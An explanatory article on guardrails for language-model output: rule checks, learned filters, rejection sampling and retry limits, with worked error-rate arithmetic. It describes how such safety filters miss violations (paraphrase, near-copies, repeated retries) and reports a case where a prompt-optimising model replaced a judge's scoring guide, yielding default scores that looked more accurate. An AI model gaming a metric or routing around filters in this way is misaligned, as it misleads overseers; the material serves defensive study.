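# Rule-Based Filters and Rejection Sampling for Language-Model Safety

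## How outputs are checked before they are released

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and companies rarely release one to users without some check on its output. These checks are called guardrails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual ones: banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model acting as judge, and, where the model runs code or calls tools, a monitor that can stop it mid-action. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a word list or a format test, while others use a trained model to score each reply. Because a language model can write different replies to the same prompt, the operator can also have it try again after a bad reply, or generate several and keep the one that scores best.

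Here, the generator is the language model whose outputs the system checks. A violation is an output that breaks the stated norm, as judged by people applying a written definition.

Trying again makes sense only because generation involves chance. The generator works through a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and one token goes onto the page. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

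p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A prompt fixes a probability distribution over replies, and the user sees one draw from it. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contrasts greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with sampling, which picks at random among the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how widely the sampling spreads.

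A model can respond acceptably to a prompt on one draw and commit a violation on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, using twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a different verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) in at least one of the twenty. Some of this variation was noise from the language model that judged the responses, and verdicts were far less stable for requests for copyrighted text, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear. Still, a tester who tries each prompt once will usually miss a violation that occurs in one draw out of twenty. The same randomness is useful to the operator, because the next draft after a bad one may be acceptable.

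### One prompt through the pipeline

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs a chat assistant under a rule that forbids it to display account numbers or recommend a particular investment. A customer writes that she has inherited £5,000 and asks what to do with it.

The generator drafts a reply, which first goes through a rule check, a fixed program that always gives the same result for the same text. Here, the check looks for digits in the pattern of an account number. The draft repeats the customer's number, so it fails, and the generator draws another. The second draft contains no such digits and moves on to a learned filter, a classifier trained to score how likely a reply is to be a violation. This draft tells the customer to buy a named fund. It scores 0.62, above the bank's threshold of 0.30, so the filter blocks it. The third draft explains how savings accounts differ from funds, scores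 0.04 and is sent. If the drafts had kept failing, the system would have stopped at a retry limit and sent a fallback reply, a fixed safe message. The bank could also have drawn all three drafts at the start and ranked them with a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score outputs.

Real systems vary most of these steps. Many check the user's message as well as the reply. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran a classifier on both sides of the conversation. When it flagged a message, the chatbot either gave a canned apology or proposed one of 1,087 harmless topics. An output check is still useful when the input is also checked. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes it the last step before the user, where it may still block a bad reply after an attack has reached the model.

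Retry limits depend on how disruptive a retry would be. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, allowed 100 attempts per prompt in a research setting. A chat service that displays text as it is generated can allow fewer. The classifier that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built for Anthropic's models checks the reply in batches of tokens during generation, so it can block a reply halfway through. By then the user has seen the opening, and the service can't generate a new reply without the user noticing.

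The fallback does not have to be a fixed message either. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most blocked requests to those models can go to a less capable model, which answers instead, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute answer. A block differs from a refusal, in which the generator itself declines. The bank's filter would treat a polite refusal like any other acceptable draft. Blocks and refusals look alike to a user, and Anthropic returns both to programmers under the same "refusal" code, with a further field that names the classifier if one was responsible.

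### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the bank draws 1,000 replies to the inheritance question, runs them all through the learned filter, and has people label whether each one follows the written norm. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 5 (misses) | 45 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 855 | 95 (false alarms) | 950 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

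Suppose a filter checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are violations. A miss, or false negative, is a violation that the filter lets through. If it misses 5 of the 50, the miss rate is 10%. A false alarm, or false positive, is an acceptable output that the filter blocks. If it blocks 95 of the 950 acceptable outputs, the false-alarm rate is also 10%. The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that pass, here 860 of 1,000, or 86%. The customer's risk is the residual violation rate, the share of released outputs that are violations. Here it is 5 of 860, or about 0.6%, compared with 5% without the filter.

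Miss rate and residual violation rate are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. They come apart once the prompt changes. If b is the share of the generator's draws that are violations, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

residual violation rate = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

With b at 5%, this gives the 0.6% above. If half of the draws for a prompt are violations and the filter's error rates stay the same, the residual rate rises to 10% and the acceptance rate falls to 50%. A filter's error rates are therefore not enough to determine the user's risk without knowing how often the generator produces violations. The calculation also favors the filter, because it assumes that the harder prompt does not raise the miss rate.

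Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 would catch some of the five misses but also block more harmless replies. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Ziegler and colleagues, whose system wrote story continuations, set the threshold as low as they could without human raters finding the filtered text noticeably worse. They could tolerate many false alarms because the system could replace a blocked draft by generating another. Cunningham and colleagues were protecting a commercial service, where a false alarm interrupts someone's work, so they set thresholds to limit the share of conversations refused. In their early comparisons, the limit was 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This limit counts correct and mistaken blocks together, and telling them apart requires labels.

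### Three things called rules

In this field, "rule" can mean a program, an instruction to a model, or guidance for a person, and writers often do not indicate which they mean.

A rule check is a program that applies explicit rules to an output. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends such rules for deterministic cases, such as keyword matches and limits on metadata, but warns that they work poorly on satire and coded language. Amer and colleagues give a formal account of the difference. If the generator can emit any finite string, a guard with no misses and no false alarms is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrasings meets that condition. Idealised policies about whether a text is true, or about what a program will do when run, do not, and every possible guard for them makes infinitely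 many mistakes. The theorem doesn't set a minimum average error rate, so a filter for meaning may still be accurate enough for ordinary use. A phrase list can also be enforced perfectly and still be a poor policy, since a bank could block every mention of fifty named funds and still let through advice about another one.

A natural-language rule is a norm in ordinary words that a trained model applies. *AdaGuard* (2026) represents a policy as an ordered list of rules, each a sentence with an identifier. The guard model receives the list and a record of the interaction, writes an analysis, and then names the rules that the interaction breaks. *Persona Guardrail* has an output "allowlist" and "blocklist" whose entries describe behaviour, such as disclosing confidential information, rather than literal strings to match. A language model decides whether a reply fits each description. Companies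 now publish rules in this form. OpenAI released a set of safety policies for teenage users, written as prompts for a classifier model, with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

The written policy for human labellers affects the filter only indirectly. People apply the policy to thousands of examples, and engineers train a classifier on the resulting labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, this classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier, whereas a model that reads the policy needs only a new prompt. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its policy-reading model, which is also slower and more expensive to run. Sometimes there is no written policy.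 In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and had the people attacking their models pick the worse of two replies, so the resulting scoring model reflects those people's sense of harm.

The bank's ban on recommending investments could exist in all of these forms at once, as a list of fund names in code, a sentence in a guard model's prompt and a page in the labellers' handbook. A reply saying that many people in her position choose a cheap index tracker would pass the list because it names no fund. The guard model might block it, and the labellers might well disagree about it.

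### Two things called rejection sampling

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to a 1951 paper by John von Neumann on drawing from a distribution q that is hard to sample directly. The method draws x from an easier distribution p and accepts it with probability q(x) / (M·p(x)), where M is a constant large enough to keep that fraction from exceeding one. The accepted draws follow q.

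Redrawing until a filter accepts is a simple case of rejection sampling. Let p be the generator's distribution for one prompt and a the acceptance rate. The target distribution q is p with every blocked reply removed and the rest scaled up, so q(x) = p(x)/a for a reply that passes and zero for one that does not. With M = 1/a, the acceptance probability q(x)/(Mp(x)) is one for every reply that passes and zero for every other. The system can therefore release a reply if it passes and draw again if it fails, without knowing a beforehand. The filter can be a rule check or a classifier. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of sampling until the output is valid JSON, a data format that other programs can read.

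Many papers on language models also use the name "rejection sampling" for best-of-n, in which the system draws n replies and releases the one that a scoring model ranks highest. Ganguli and colleagues used the name for a method that generated 16 replies and showed the person attacking the model the two least harmful ones. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) treats "Best-of-K rejection sampling" and filtering by a threshold as separate procedures. The user may receive a different reply depending on which method the system uses. If three drafts of the bank's reply score 0.62, 0.45 and 0.41 for violation and the threshold is 0.30, redrawing rejects all three and continues, perhaps until the fallback reply. Best-of-three releases the draft that scores 0.41, because it always releases one of its drafts, even when all of them are violations.

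Calling best-of-n "rejection sampling" has some basis. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a version of rejection sampling in which the chance of accepting a reply depends on the reward model's score and on a parameter β, which should be small when the reward model is reliable. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring reply is accepted, which is best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reserves "rejection sampling" for fine-tuning the generator on its own best outputs, and calls best-of-n a close relative that leaves the generator unchanged. Below, rejection sampling means redrawing until a filter accepts the output.

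### From safety layers to cascades

In 2020 Xu and colleagues at Facebook described a separate classifier for unsafe language as a classic method. They tested one as a "safety layer" around a chatbot, and also tried word lists that blocked banned phrases during generation. Two years later, in research settings, Anthropic ranked sixteen drafts at a time, and Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research redrew up to a hundred times. Large commercial services have since turned to cascades, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. OpenAI described such a system in October 2025 and said that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of computing in some recent launches. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues presented in 2026 flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. As of late 2026, Anthropic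 runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and acknowledges that they still block requests they should not. Its newest layer, described by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, has the model grade each conversation after replying, which is too late to block that reply. On Claude Fable 5 this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate, though the comparison is with that classifier's judgments rather than those of human reviewers.

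## Deterministic rule checks

A rule check compares a text or a model's proposed action with a predefined standard, such as a list or a pattern. Five kinds are common.

| Kind of check | What goes in | What the program compares | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase list | The text, split into words | Each word or phrase with the listed ones | Pass, or block with the entry that matched |
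| Regular expression | The text as a string of characters | Every stretch of the text with a pattern | The matches, which the system can block or mask |
| Hash matching | Short overlapping pieces of the text | A code computed from each piece with the codes of known texts | The copied passages and their length |
| Format validator | An output meant for another program | Its structure with a grammar or specification | Valid, or invalid with an error message |
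| Permission rule | A user, an action and its target | The request with stored records of roles and ownership | Allow or block |

The author of a word list has to decide what counts as a match. An exact comparison misses plurals and verb endings, so Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, reduced words to their stems first. They had language models play Taboo in Italian. This party game is a harmless test of word blocking because a player has to describe a word without using certain related words. Lists for commercial use can be long. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a recommended national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, it calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries. Word lists also catch innocent text. *Mitigating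 harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives the example of a sentence about gay people's political power.

A regular expression describes the shape of a string. If the bank's account numbers have eight digits, its check might search for `\b\d{8}\b`, eight digits with no letter or digit on either side. This also matches a date written as 20261205, and it misses an account number with a space in the middle. Names have no such shape. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) had models summarise conversations with a personnel department without revealing names or contact details. One of their patterns matches "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as" followed by a capitalised word. It catches "an employee called John", but it would also block "a course called Leadership" and pass "John asked for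 leave".

Hash matching looks for copied text. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option in Copilot, the company's programming assistant, that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. GitHub now also offers a feature that points out such matches, which typically occur in under 1% of suggestions.

Searching a huge collection for every suggestion would be slow, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used a Bloom filter, which is a row of bits that starts as all zeros. To store a passage, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those bits to one. To look a passage up, it checks whether all its positions hold a one. The filter never misses a stored passage, but it occasionally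 flags other passages by coincidence, at a low rate that can be calculated. They kept the filter to 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte training set by storing only sequences that occur more than once, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. A passage that appears only once in the training data can therefore still get through.

When an output fails a format validator, such as a JSON parser or a compiler, how the surrounding system responds matters as much as the check. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a model that rated code from 1 to 5 while a second model kept rewriting its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned prose with no ratings, and the parser filled in a 3 for every quality instead of reporting an error. Since 3 was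 closer to the human average than the earlier ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

Permission rules apply to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as databases or email. The wording of an action may not show whether it is acceptable. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) gives the example of a request to a web application for the contents of a private book. The owner's request and an intruder's look the same, and the system can tell them apart only by checking the database entry that names the owner. The bank could run this kind of check whenever its assistant tries to access an account. The check would use the bank's records, so a customer could not change the result by telling the assistant that the account is hers.

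### Where a rule can act

A rule can run on the finished draft, on the partial draft as it grows, or inside the step that picks the next token. Checking the finished draft works with any generator, including one the operator can reach only through another company's interface. It also works for rules about the whole text, such as whether a JSON object is complete. However, it wastes computation when a draft fails, because the generator has already written the whole draft.

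A prefix filter checks partial text and stops a draft as soon as it finds an error. This is safe only if no continuation could correct the error. A banned word stays banned whatever follows it, but many other errors depend on what comes next. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a model writing database queries repeatedly used a column called `results.status`, which did not exist. A filter that stopped every draft at that point would also have stopped queries for `results.statusId`, which did exist, because that name begins with `results.status`.

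A program can block tokens before the generator chooses the next one by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested a blocklist that prevented GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from generating the listed words. It also tested a gentler method that raised the scores of non-toxic tokens without ruling any out. Ippolito and colleagues blocked any token that would complete a stored sequence and let the generator pick another, which kept the rest of the draft. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists the ready-made tools Guardrails AI, which validates output after generation, and Guidance, which can restrict generation to a regular expression, a grammar or a fixed set of options.

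Tokens are often fragments of words, so blocking them is clumsy. Candussio and colleagues compared two methods. The first listed the tokens to block before generation began, including any that started with a forbidden stem or formed the start of one. One card forbade an Italian exclamation containing *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"), so this method blocked 2,171 tokens, among them common prepositions and pieces of unrelated words. The second method let the model finish each word, then compared the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If it matched, the method went back to the start of the word and blocked the token there.

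With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 98.5% of descriptions followed the rules under the advance ban and 96.4% under the backtracking method. The figure was 91.2% when the model was only told to avoid the words, and 34.0% when it was not told which words the card forbade. Almost all the remaining failures under blocking were descriptions containing the target word itself, which any human player knows not to say but which was not among the listed words.

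Blocking tokens also produces a different mix of replies from checking finished drafts. Suppose half of the bank's drafts begin "You could buy", and nine in ten of those name a listed fund. The other half begin "A savings account", and one in ten of those name a listed fund. If the system discards every finished draft that names a listed fund and redraws, acceptable drafts from the first group make up 5% of all drafts and those from the second make up 45%, so only one released reply in ten begins "You could buy". If the system blocks fund names token by token, half of the replies still begin that way, because the generator has already written those words when the rule first applies. It then has to finish the sentence with something that is not on the list, perhaps a fund that the bank forgot to include.

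### What an exact rule guarantees

Anyone can rerun a rule check to see which entry or pattern caused a block. Verdicts from language models are harder to audit. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), four general-purpose models judged whether cases complied with regulations. They were right 90.3% to 91.9% of the time, but scored low on a measure of how much their verdicts depended on the rule in the prompt. An auditor would therefore learn little from the rule about why a model had blocked a particular case.

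Rules are also fast and cheap to run. In one test of 55 requests, Ndebugre's guard, which relied mostly on rules, took about a millisecond for a typical decision and cost $0.003 in total. A guard that sent every request to a language model took 1.39 seconds and cost $0.029.

A rule can exactly enforce a norm about the form of a text. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present BloomScrub, a system that prevents long word-for-word quotations from a protected collection. It standardizes spacing, punctuation and capitalization, stores every 25-character sequence of the collection in a Bloom filter, and looks up every 25-character sequence of the reply. Overlapping matches count as one quotation, so 26 consecutive matches, each starting one character after the last, make a 50-character quotation. If any quotation reaches the length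 limit, the system shows a language model the copied passages, has it rewrite the reply, and runs the check again. After a set number of failed rewrites, the system can refuse to answer.

With the refusal switched on, no reply containing a quotation over the limit can reach the user, however badly the rewriting model performs. This guarantee depends only on the Bloom filter, which never misses a match. In tests on news articles, the longest overlap between a reply and the original text fell from 542 characters to 54 on one dataset and from 314 to 50 on another, while the replies kept most of their factual content. The rule can be too strict, since a long official name may exceed the limit without any improper copying.

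### Why the guarantee stops at form

Suppose the bank's customer asks, "Should I put it all into the fund my brother uses?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, I would." The reply breaks the rule against recommending investments. If she had asked whether to compare fees first, the same reply would have been fine. A check that receives only the reply must give the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one wrong. Giving it the question as well would settle this pair, but no list can cover every way people might ask for the same advice. This is the practical side of the theorem by Amer and colleagues, which separates policies that an algorithm can decide for every text from those that it cannot.

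Filters against copying have the same gap. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every stored sequence from the output, and found that models still produced close copies, with a changed spelling, different punctuation or a synonym. This happened even when nobody was trying to get around the filter. Copilot's matching option also let through code that differed only superficially from a well-known original. Counting close copies as well as exact ones up to doubled the number of memorised passages the team found in unfiltered output, though they warn that their cut-off for a close copy may not match human judgement.

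A rule can also reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference. Wahi's system had to find the passage in a contract that a human reviewer had marked. An answer passed if the number of distinct words it shared with the marked passage was at least half the number of distinct words in the two combined. Answers that left out standard legal phrases or replaced a middle stretch with an ellipsis fell below this threshold, although people judged them correct. Because the measure repeated the same errors every time, its consistency was not evidence of its accuracy.

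In the Taboo experiment, people read the models' descriptions and tried to guess the target word. They succeeded 38.1% of the time when the program had blocked the forbidden words during generation, and 23.4% of the time when the model only had instructions to avoid them. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases. This helps in Taboo, but it also means that a model can still convey a subject clearly when an operator bans words to keep that subject out of the conversation.

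### Word lists and learned filters on the same chatbot

Xu and colleagues (2020) tested both approaches on a single system, Facebook's BlenderBot. BlenderBot wrote its replies with beam search, building ten candidates in parallel and keeping the most probable ones. For the word-list test, the researchers dropped any continuation that would complete a listed word or phrase. They then had the chatbot reply to 2,000 conversations from Reddit, a discussion site with a good deal of abusive language.

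Without the word list, 1.7% of the replies contained a listed word, and a trained classifier flagged 10.0% as offensive. With the list, no replies contained a listed word, and the classifier flagged 9.1%. A different word list reduced the flagged share to 7.9%. With either list, the replies were almost as close to human ones as before. However, most of the replies flagged without a list had contained no word from the first list, so even if every reply with a listed word had become harmless, the flagged share would have fallen only to 8.3%. The team concluded that the chatbot could still write an unsafe reply using only permitted words, and dropped the method.

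They tested the learned filters on a harder set of 180 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and had three people judge each reply. Without a filter, 55.0% of the model's replies were acceptable. Adding a classifier that triggered a canned change of subject raised the share to 87.2%, and a classifier also trained on about 5,000 such conversations raised it to 94.4%. Those training conversations came from the same collection effort as the test, which probably helped, and a filter might do worse against a new kind of provocation.

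The second classifier was also less intrusive, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies in ordinary, friendly chats, against 2.6% for the first. People who compared whole conversations showed no significant preference for the unfiltered chatbot over either filtered version. The human test did not include the word lists, so the two sets of figures do not directly measure how much better a learned filter is. They do suggest that a word list could not catch most of the offensive replies.

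Word lists have had larger effects elsewhere. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) added a word list to a method that steers each token choice away from toxic language, and tested it on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. At the strongest steering setting, the list cut the rate of toxic output from 44.7% to 8.0%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks to a language model, from 7.2 to 19.7. Listed words were probably more common in responses to these prompts than in BlenderBot's replies, which would give the list more to remove.

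### Filters learned from a model's own errors

It is hard to predict how a model will fail, so Kim and colleagues based their rules on a model's actual mistakes. They drew between 50 and 500 outputs from a small model and used an automatic test, such as a compiler, to separate the valid ones from the invalid ones. They grouped the failures by error message and gave each group to a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote short Python programs to recognise the error in a partial draft. The resulting filter is an ordinary rule check that a person can read, and it runs without the larger model.

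A filter is sound if every draft that it stops would have ended up invalid however the generator continued it. Proving this is often impossible, so the researchers settled for a weaker condition, distributional soundness. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces the complete output y on the prompts in question, they required that

Σ p(y) < ε, summed over all valid outputs y that the filter would stop.

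They set ε at 1% and estimated the sum from samples of the model's valid outputs and a separate set of correct answers. A filter may therefore forbid something legitimate if the model hardly ever does it. One filter rejected any TypeScript program that began with whitespace. TypeScript allows this, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's programs almost never compiled when they started that way. Gemma 3 12B often began correct programs with a blank line, so the same filter would have blocked them.

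The models' errors were repetitive. In MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three filters caught 51.7% of the invalid programs from Qwen2.5-7B, which kept using operations that do not exist. When a filter fired during generation, the system abandoned the draft and tried again using constrained adaptive rejection sampling, which also lowers the chance of repeating the same path. After three rounds of learning, the share of Qwen2.5-14B's MLIR programs that compiled rose from 27.5% to 71.0%. Restricting the output to a formal grammar helped much less, because a grammar can require an operation's name to have the right form without checking that the operation exists.

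The personnel summaries are closer to a safety problem. Depending on the model, the filters caught between 55.6% and 95.3% of the summaries that leaked protected details, and summaries written with the filters kept about as much of the permitted information as those written without them. Most leaks were names introduced in a few stock phrases, which is why filters learned from one model also worked fairly well on others. Filters transferred poorly in MLIR, where they caught an average of 69.4% of errors from the model they were learned from and 24.4% of errors from other models.

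When a model rarely fails, filters have few failures to learn from. Gemma already wrote valid TypeScript 95.0% of the time, and the filters learned from its 25 failures caught only 4.0% of them. This is a serious limit for safety uses, where the violations that matter most may be the rarest. Retrying can also use many more tokens. Filtering added 26.5% to the average number of tokens per summary, but Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 46 tokens per TypeScript program to 467. A program that compiles may also still do the wrong thing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, was the only one to solve more than two extra programming tasks out of 50, although most of the others wrote noticeably more programs that compiled.

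### Rules about who may do what

Rules are better suited to checking permission than offensiveness, because an organisation usually has a record of what each person is permitted to do. BACGUARD, which Ndebugre published in November 2026, sits between users and a web application and checks requests that the application fails to check properly. It confirms who is asking, looks up in the application's database who owns the requested item, and evaluates a single condition, permitted(principal, action, resource), where the principal is the user. It passes unclear cases to a language model, which also looks for other people's data in the application's responses. The test requests came from scripts and automated browsers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an AI agent's tool calls, though an agent calling a web service sends the same kind of request.

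On one deliberately vulnerable application, 98% of attacks succeeded without protection. A conventional web firewall, which checks requests for suspicious wording, stopped 40% of the attacks and disrupted 25% of legitimate requests. BACGUARD stopped all 150 attacks and blocked no legitimate requests. The attacks were five scenarios, each repeated thirty times, so they test consistency more than coverage. Results were similar on five other applications, and in a larger test BACGUARD allowed all 1,732 legitimate requests.

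Between 88% and 90% of decisions needed no language model. A standard policy program made equally good decisions about requests when given the same facts about identity and ownership, which suggests that the hard part is getting those facts. Even with the facts, the rules on requests missed one of the five attack scenarios, in which the request was acceptable but the response contained another user's data. The language model that read the responses caught this violation, though Ndebugre points out that another way of inspecting responses might have worked as well.

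An access rule can also be exact and still wrong about who should have access. In a small set of artificial cases with shared files and delegated rights, an owner-only rule blocked three of five legitimate users. The later version of BACGUARD, which also reads the tables that record sharing, blocked none of the five. If the records are inconclusive, it leaves the decision to the application or a further review.

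## Rejection sampling: redrawing until the filter accepts

When a rule check or a learned filter blocks a draft, rejection sampling draws another. With a limit of N attempts, the procedure is:

1. Draw a reply from the generator.
2. Run the filter. If the reply passes, send it and stop.
3. If the reply fails and the system has made fewer than N attempts, return to step 1.
4. If all N attempts have failed, send the fallback reply.

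Each attempt starts from the same prompt, without the rejected drafts, so the attempts are independent draws from one distribution. The method is therefore of little use with greedy decoding, where a second draft usually repeats the first. When Larsen changed only the random seed, 5% to 12% of harmful requests got a different verdict under greedy decoding, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

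### The distribution of accepted replies

Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes reply y to a given prompt, and let a be the acceptance rate for that prompt. The system releases y on attempt k if the first k − 1 drafts fail and the next one is y, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1) · p(y). Adding this up over N attempts gives, for any reply that passes the filter,

P(release y) = p(y)/a · (1 − (1 − a)^N).

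The factor on the right is the probability that the system releases a draft, since (1 − a)^N is the chance of N rejections in a row. Dividing by it leaves p(y)/a, the generator's distribution conditioned on passing the filter, which is the same as with no retry limit. Raising the limit makes the fallback reply rarer but does not change the distribution of the drafts that are released.

Rejection sampling also preserves the relative odds of any two replies that pass the filter. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the ratio is still 100 afterwards. Redrawing therefore does not make the accepted replies more accurate or helpful.

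The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far the filtered distribution q has moved from the generator's distribution p. It is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over replies y drawn from q. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is 1/a for every accepted reply, where a is the fraction of drafts that pass, so the divergence is −ln a. It is 0.15 when 86% of drafts pass and 2.3 when 10% do. No other distribution that always satisfies the filter is closer to p by this measure. Ziegler and colleagues used the measure to choose thresholds while training their injury filter.

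Without a retry limit, the expected number of draws is 1/a. For the bank's inheritance question, where 86% of drafts pass, that is 1.16 draws, and four rejections in a row happen about once in 2,600 conversations. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the system needs ten draws on average and rejects the first four 66% of the time. These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, so using an acceptance rate averaged over prompts gives the wrong answer. If half the prompts have a rate of 100% and the other half 10%, the true average is 5.5 draws per prompt, but calculating it from the average rate of 55% gives 1.8.

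### Ordinary prompts and hard prompts

For a prompt where a share b of the drafts are violations, and a filter with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the residual violation rate is again

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

The denominator is the acceptance rate a. A released reply is a draft that passed the filter, so the residual rate is the same however many attempts the system makes. The number of attempts, N, does affect the chance that the user sees a violation on a given prompt, which is the residual rate multiplied by 1 − (1 − a)^N.

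If a filter's m and f are both 6%, the residual rate is about 0.06% on an ordinary prompt, where 1% of drafts are violations. On a hard prompt, where 95% of drafts are violations, the residual rate is about 55%, because the missed violations outnumber the few acceptable drafts that pass. The table shows the outcomes for each prompt under different retry limits.

| Prompt and outcome | One try | Four tries | Sixteen tries |
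|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: violation released | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary: fallback reply | 6.9% | 0.002% | almost 0% |
| Hard: violation released | 5.7% | 19% | 45% |
| Hard: acceptable reply released | 4.7% | 16% | 37% |
| Hard: fallback reply | 90% | 64% | 17% |

On the ordinary prompt, retries nearly eliminate the fallback reply and add almost no risk. On the hard prompt, the fallback reply protects the user, and each retry increases the chance that a violation gets past the filter. These results assume the filter has the same error rates on both prompts. If its miss rate were higher on the hard prompt, say 30%, the chance of releasing a violation would be 29% with one try and 69% with four.

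Violation rates vary widely between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigned each query a probability of producing an unwanted output and found that the largest observed probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Operators of a service with more users than testers should therefore expect prompts that are more likely to cause violations than those the testers saw. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query, even without hostile intent, can change its probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. In Larsen's tests, requests for copyrighted text drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, so prompts with a violation rate near one half are easy to find, at least for small models.

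The best evidence that retries can backfire comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. The benchmark's own tests served as the filter, and more thorough tests showed which of the passing programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those released rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

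They then scored each outcome, giving one point for a correct program, none for giving up and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best retry limit was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though the scoring did not penalize extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. At lower penalties, the best limit depended more on the model, since the false-pass rate climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models.

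Weaker models also produced more wrong programs among those that passed, as the formula predicts for a generator with a higher b. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since found the same relationship on three coding benchmarks. The arithmetic applies to any filter that sometimes misses bad outputs, although a missed bug is not a safety violation and these tests never rejected a correct program.

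### When to stop trying

The right limit on tries depends on how common hard prompts are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is like the hard one above and the rest are ordinary. Out of a million prompts, a system with one try sends about 69,600 fallback replies and 656 violations. Allowing a second try cuts the fallback replies to about 5,500 and raises the violations to 749. Most operators would accept that tradeoff. Going from four tries to sixteen removes only about 490 more fallback replies and adds about 260 violations, nearly all of them on hard prompts.

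Later retries are less likely to pass because each rejection is evidence that the prompt is hard. In this example, the probability that a prompt is hard starts at 0.1% and rises to 1.3% after one rejection, 15% after two, 69% after three and 97% after four. An operator can therefore set a low retry limit for everyone, or send the fallback early when the evidence is strong. The filter's score may also help. A first draft that scores 0.95 for violation is probably stronger evidence of a hard prompt than one that scores 0.32, just over the bank's threshold, so the bank could skip the retries in the first case and allow them in the second.

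Another remedy is to require each draft to pass more than one check. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the effect for t checks whose errors are independent of each other. In the notation used here, the odds that an accepted draft is a violation are

b/(1 − b) · (m/(1 − f))^t.

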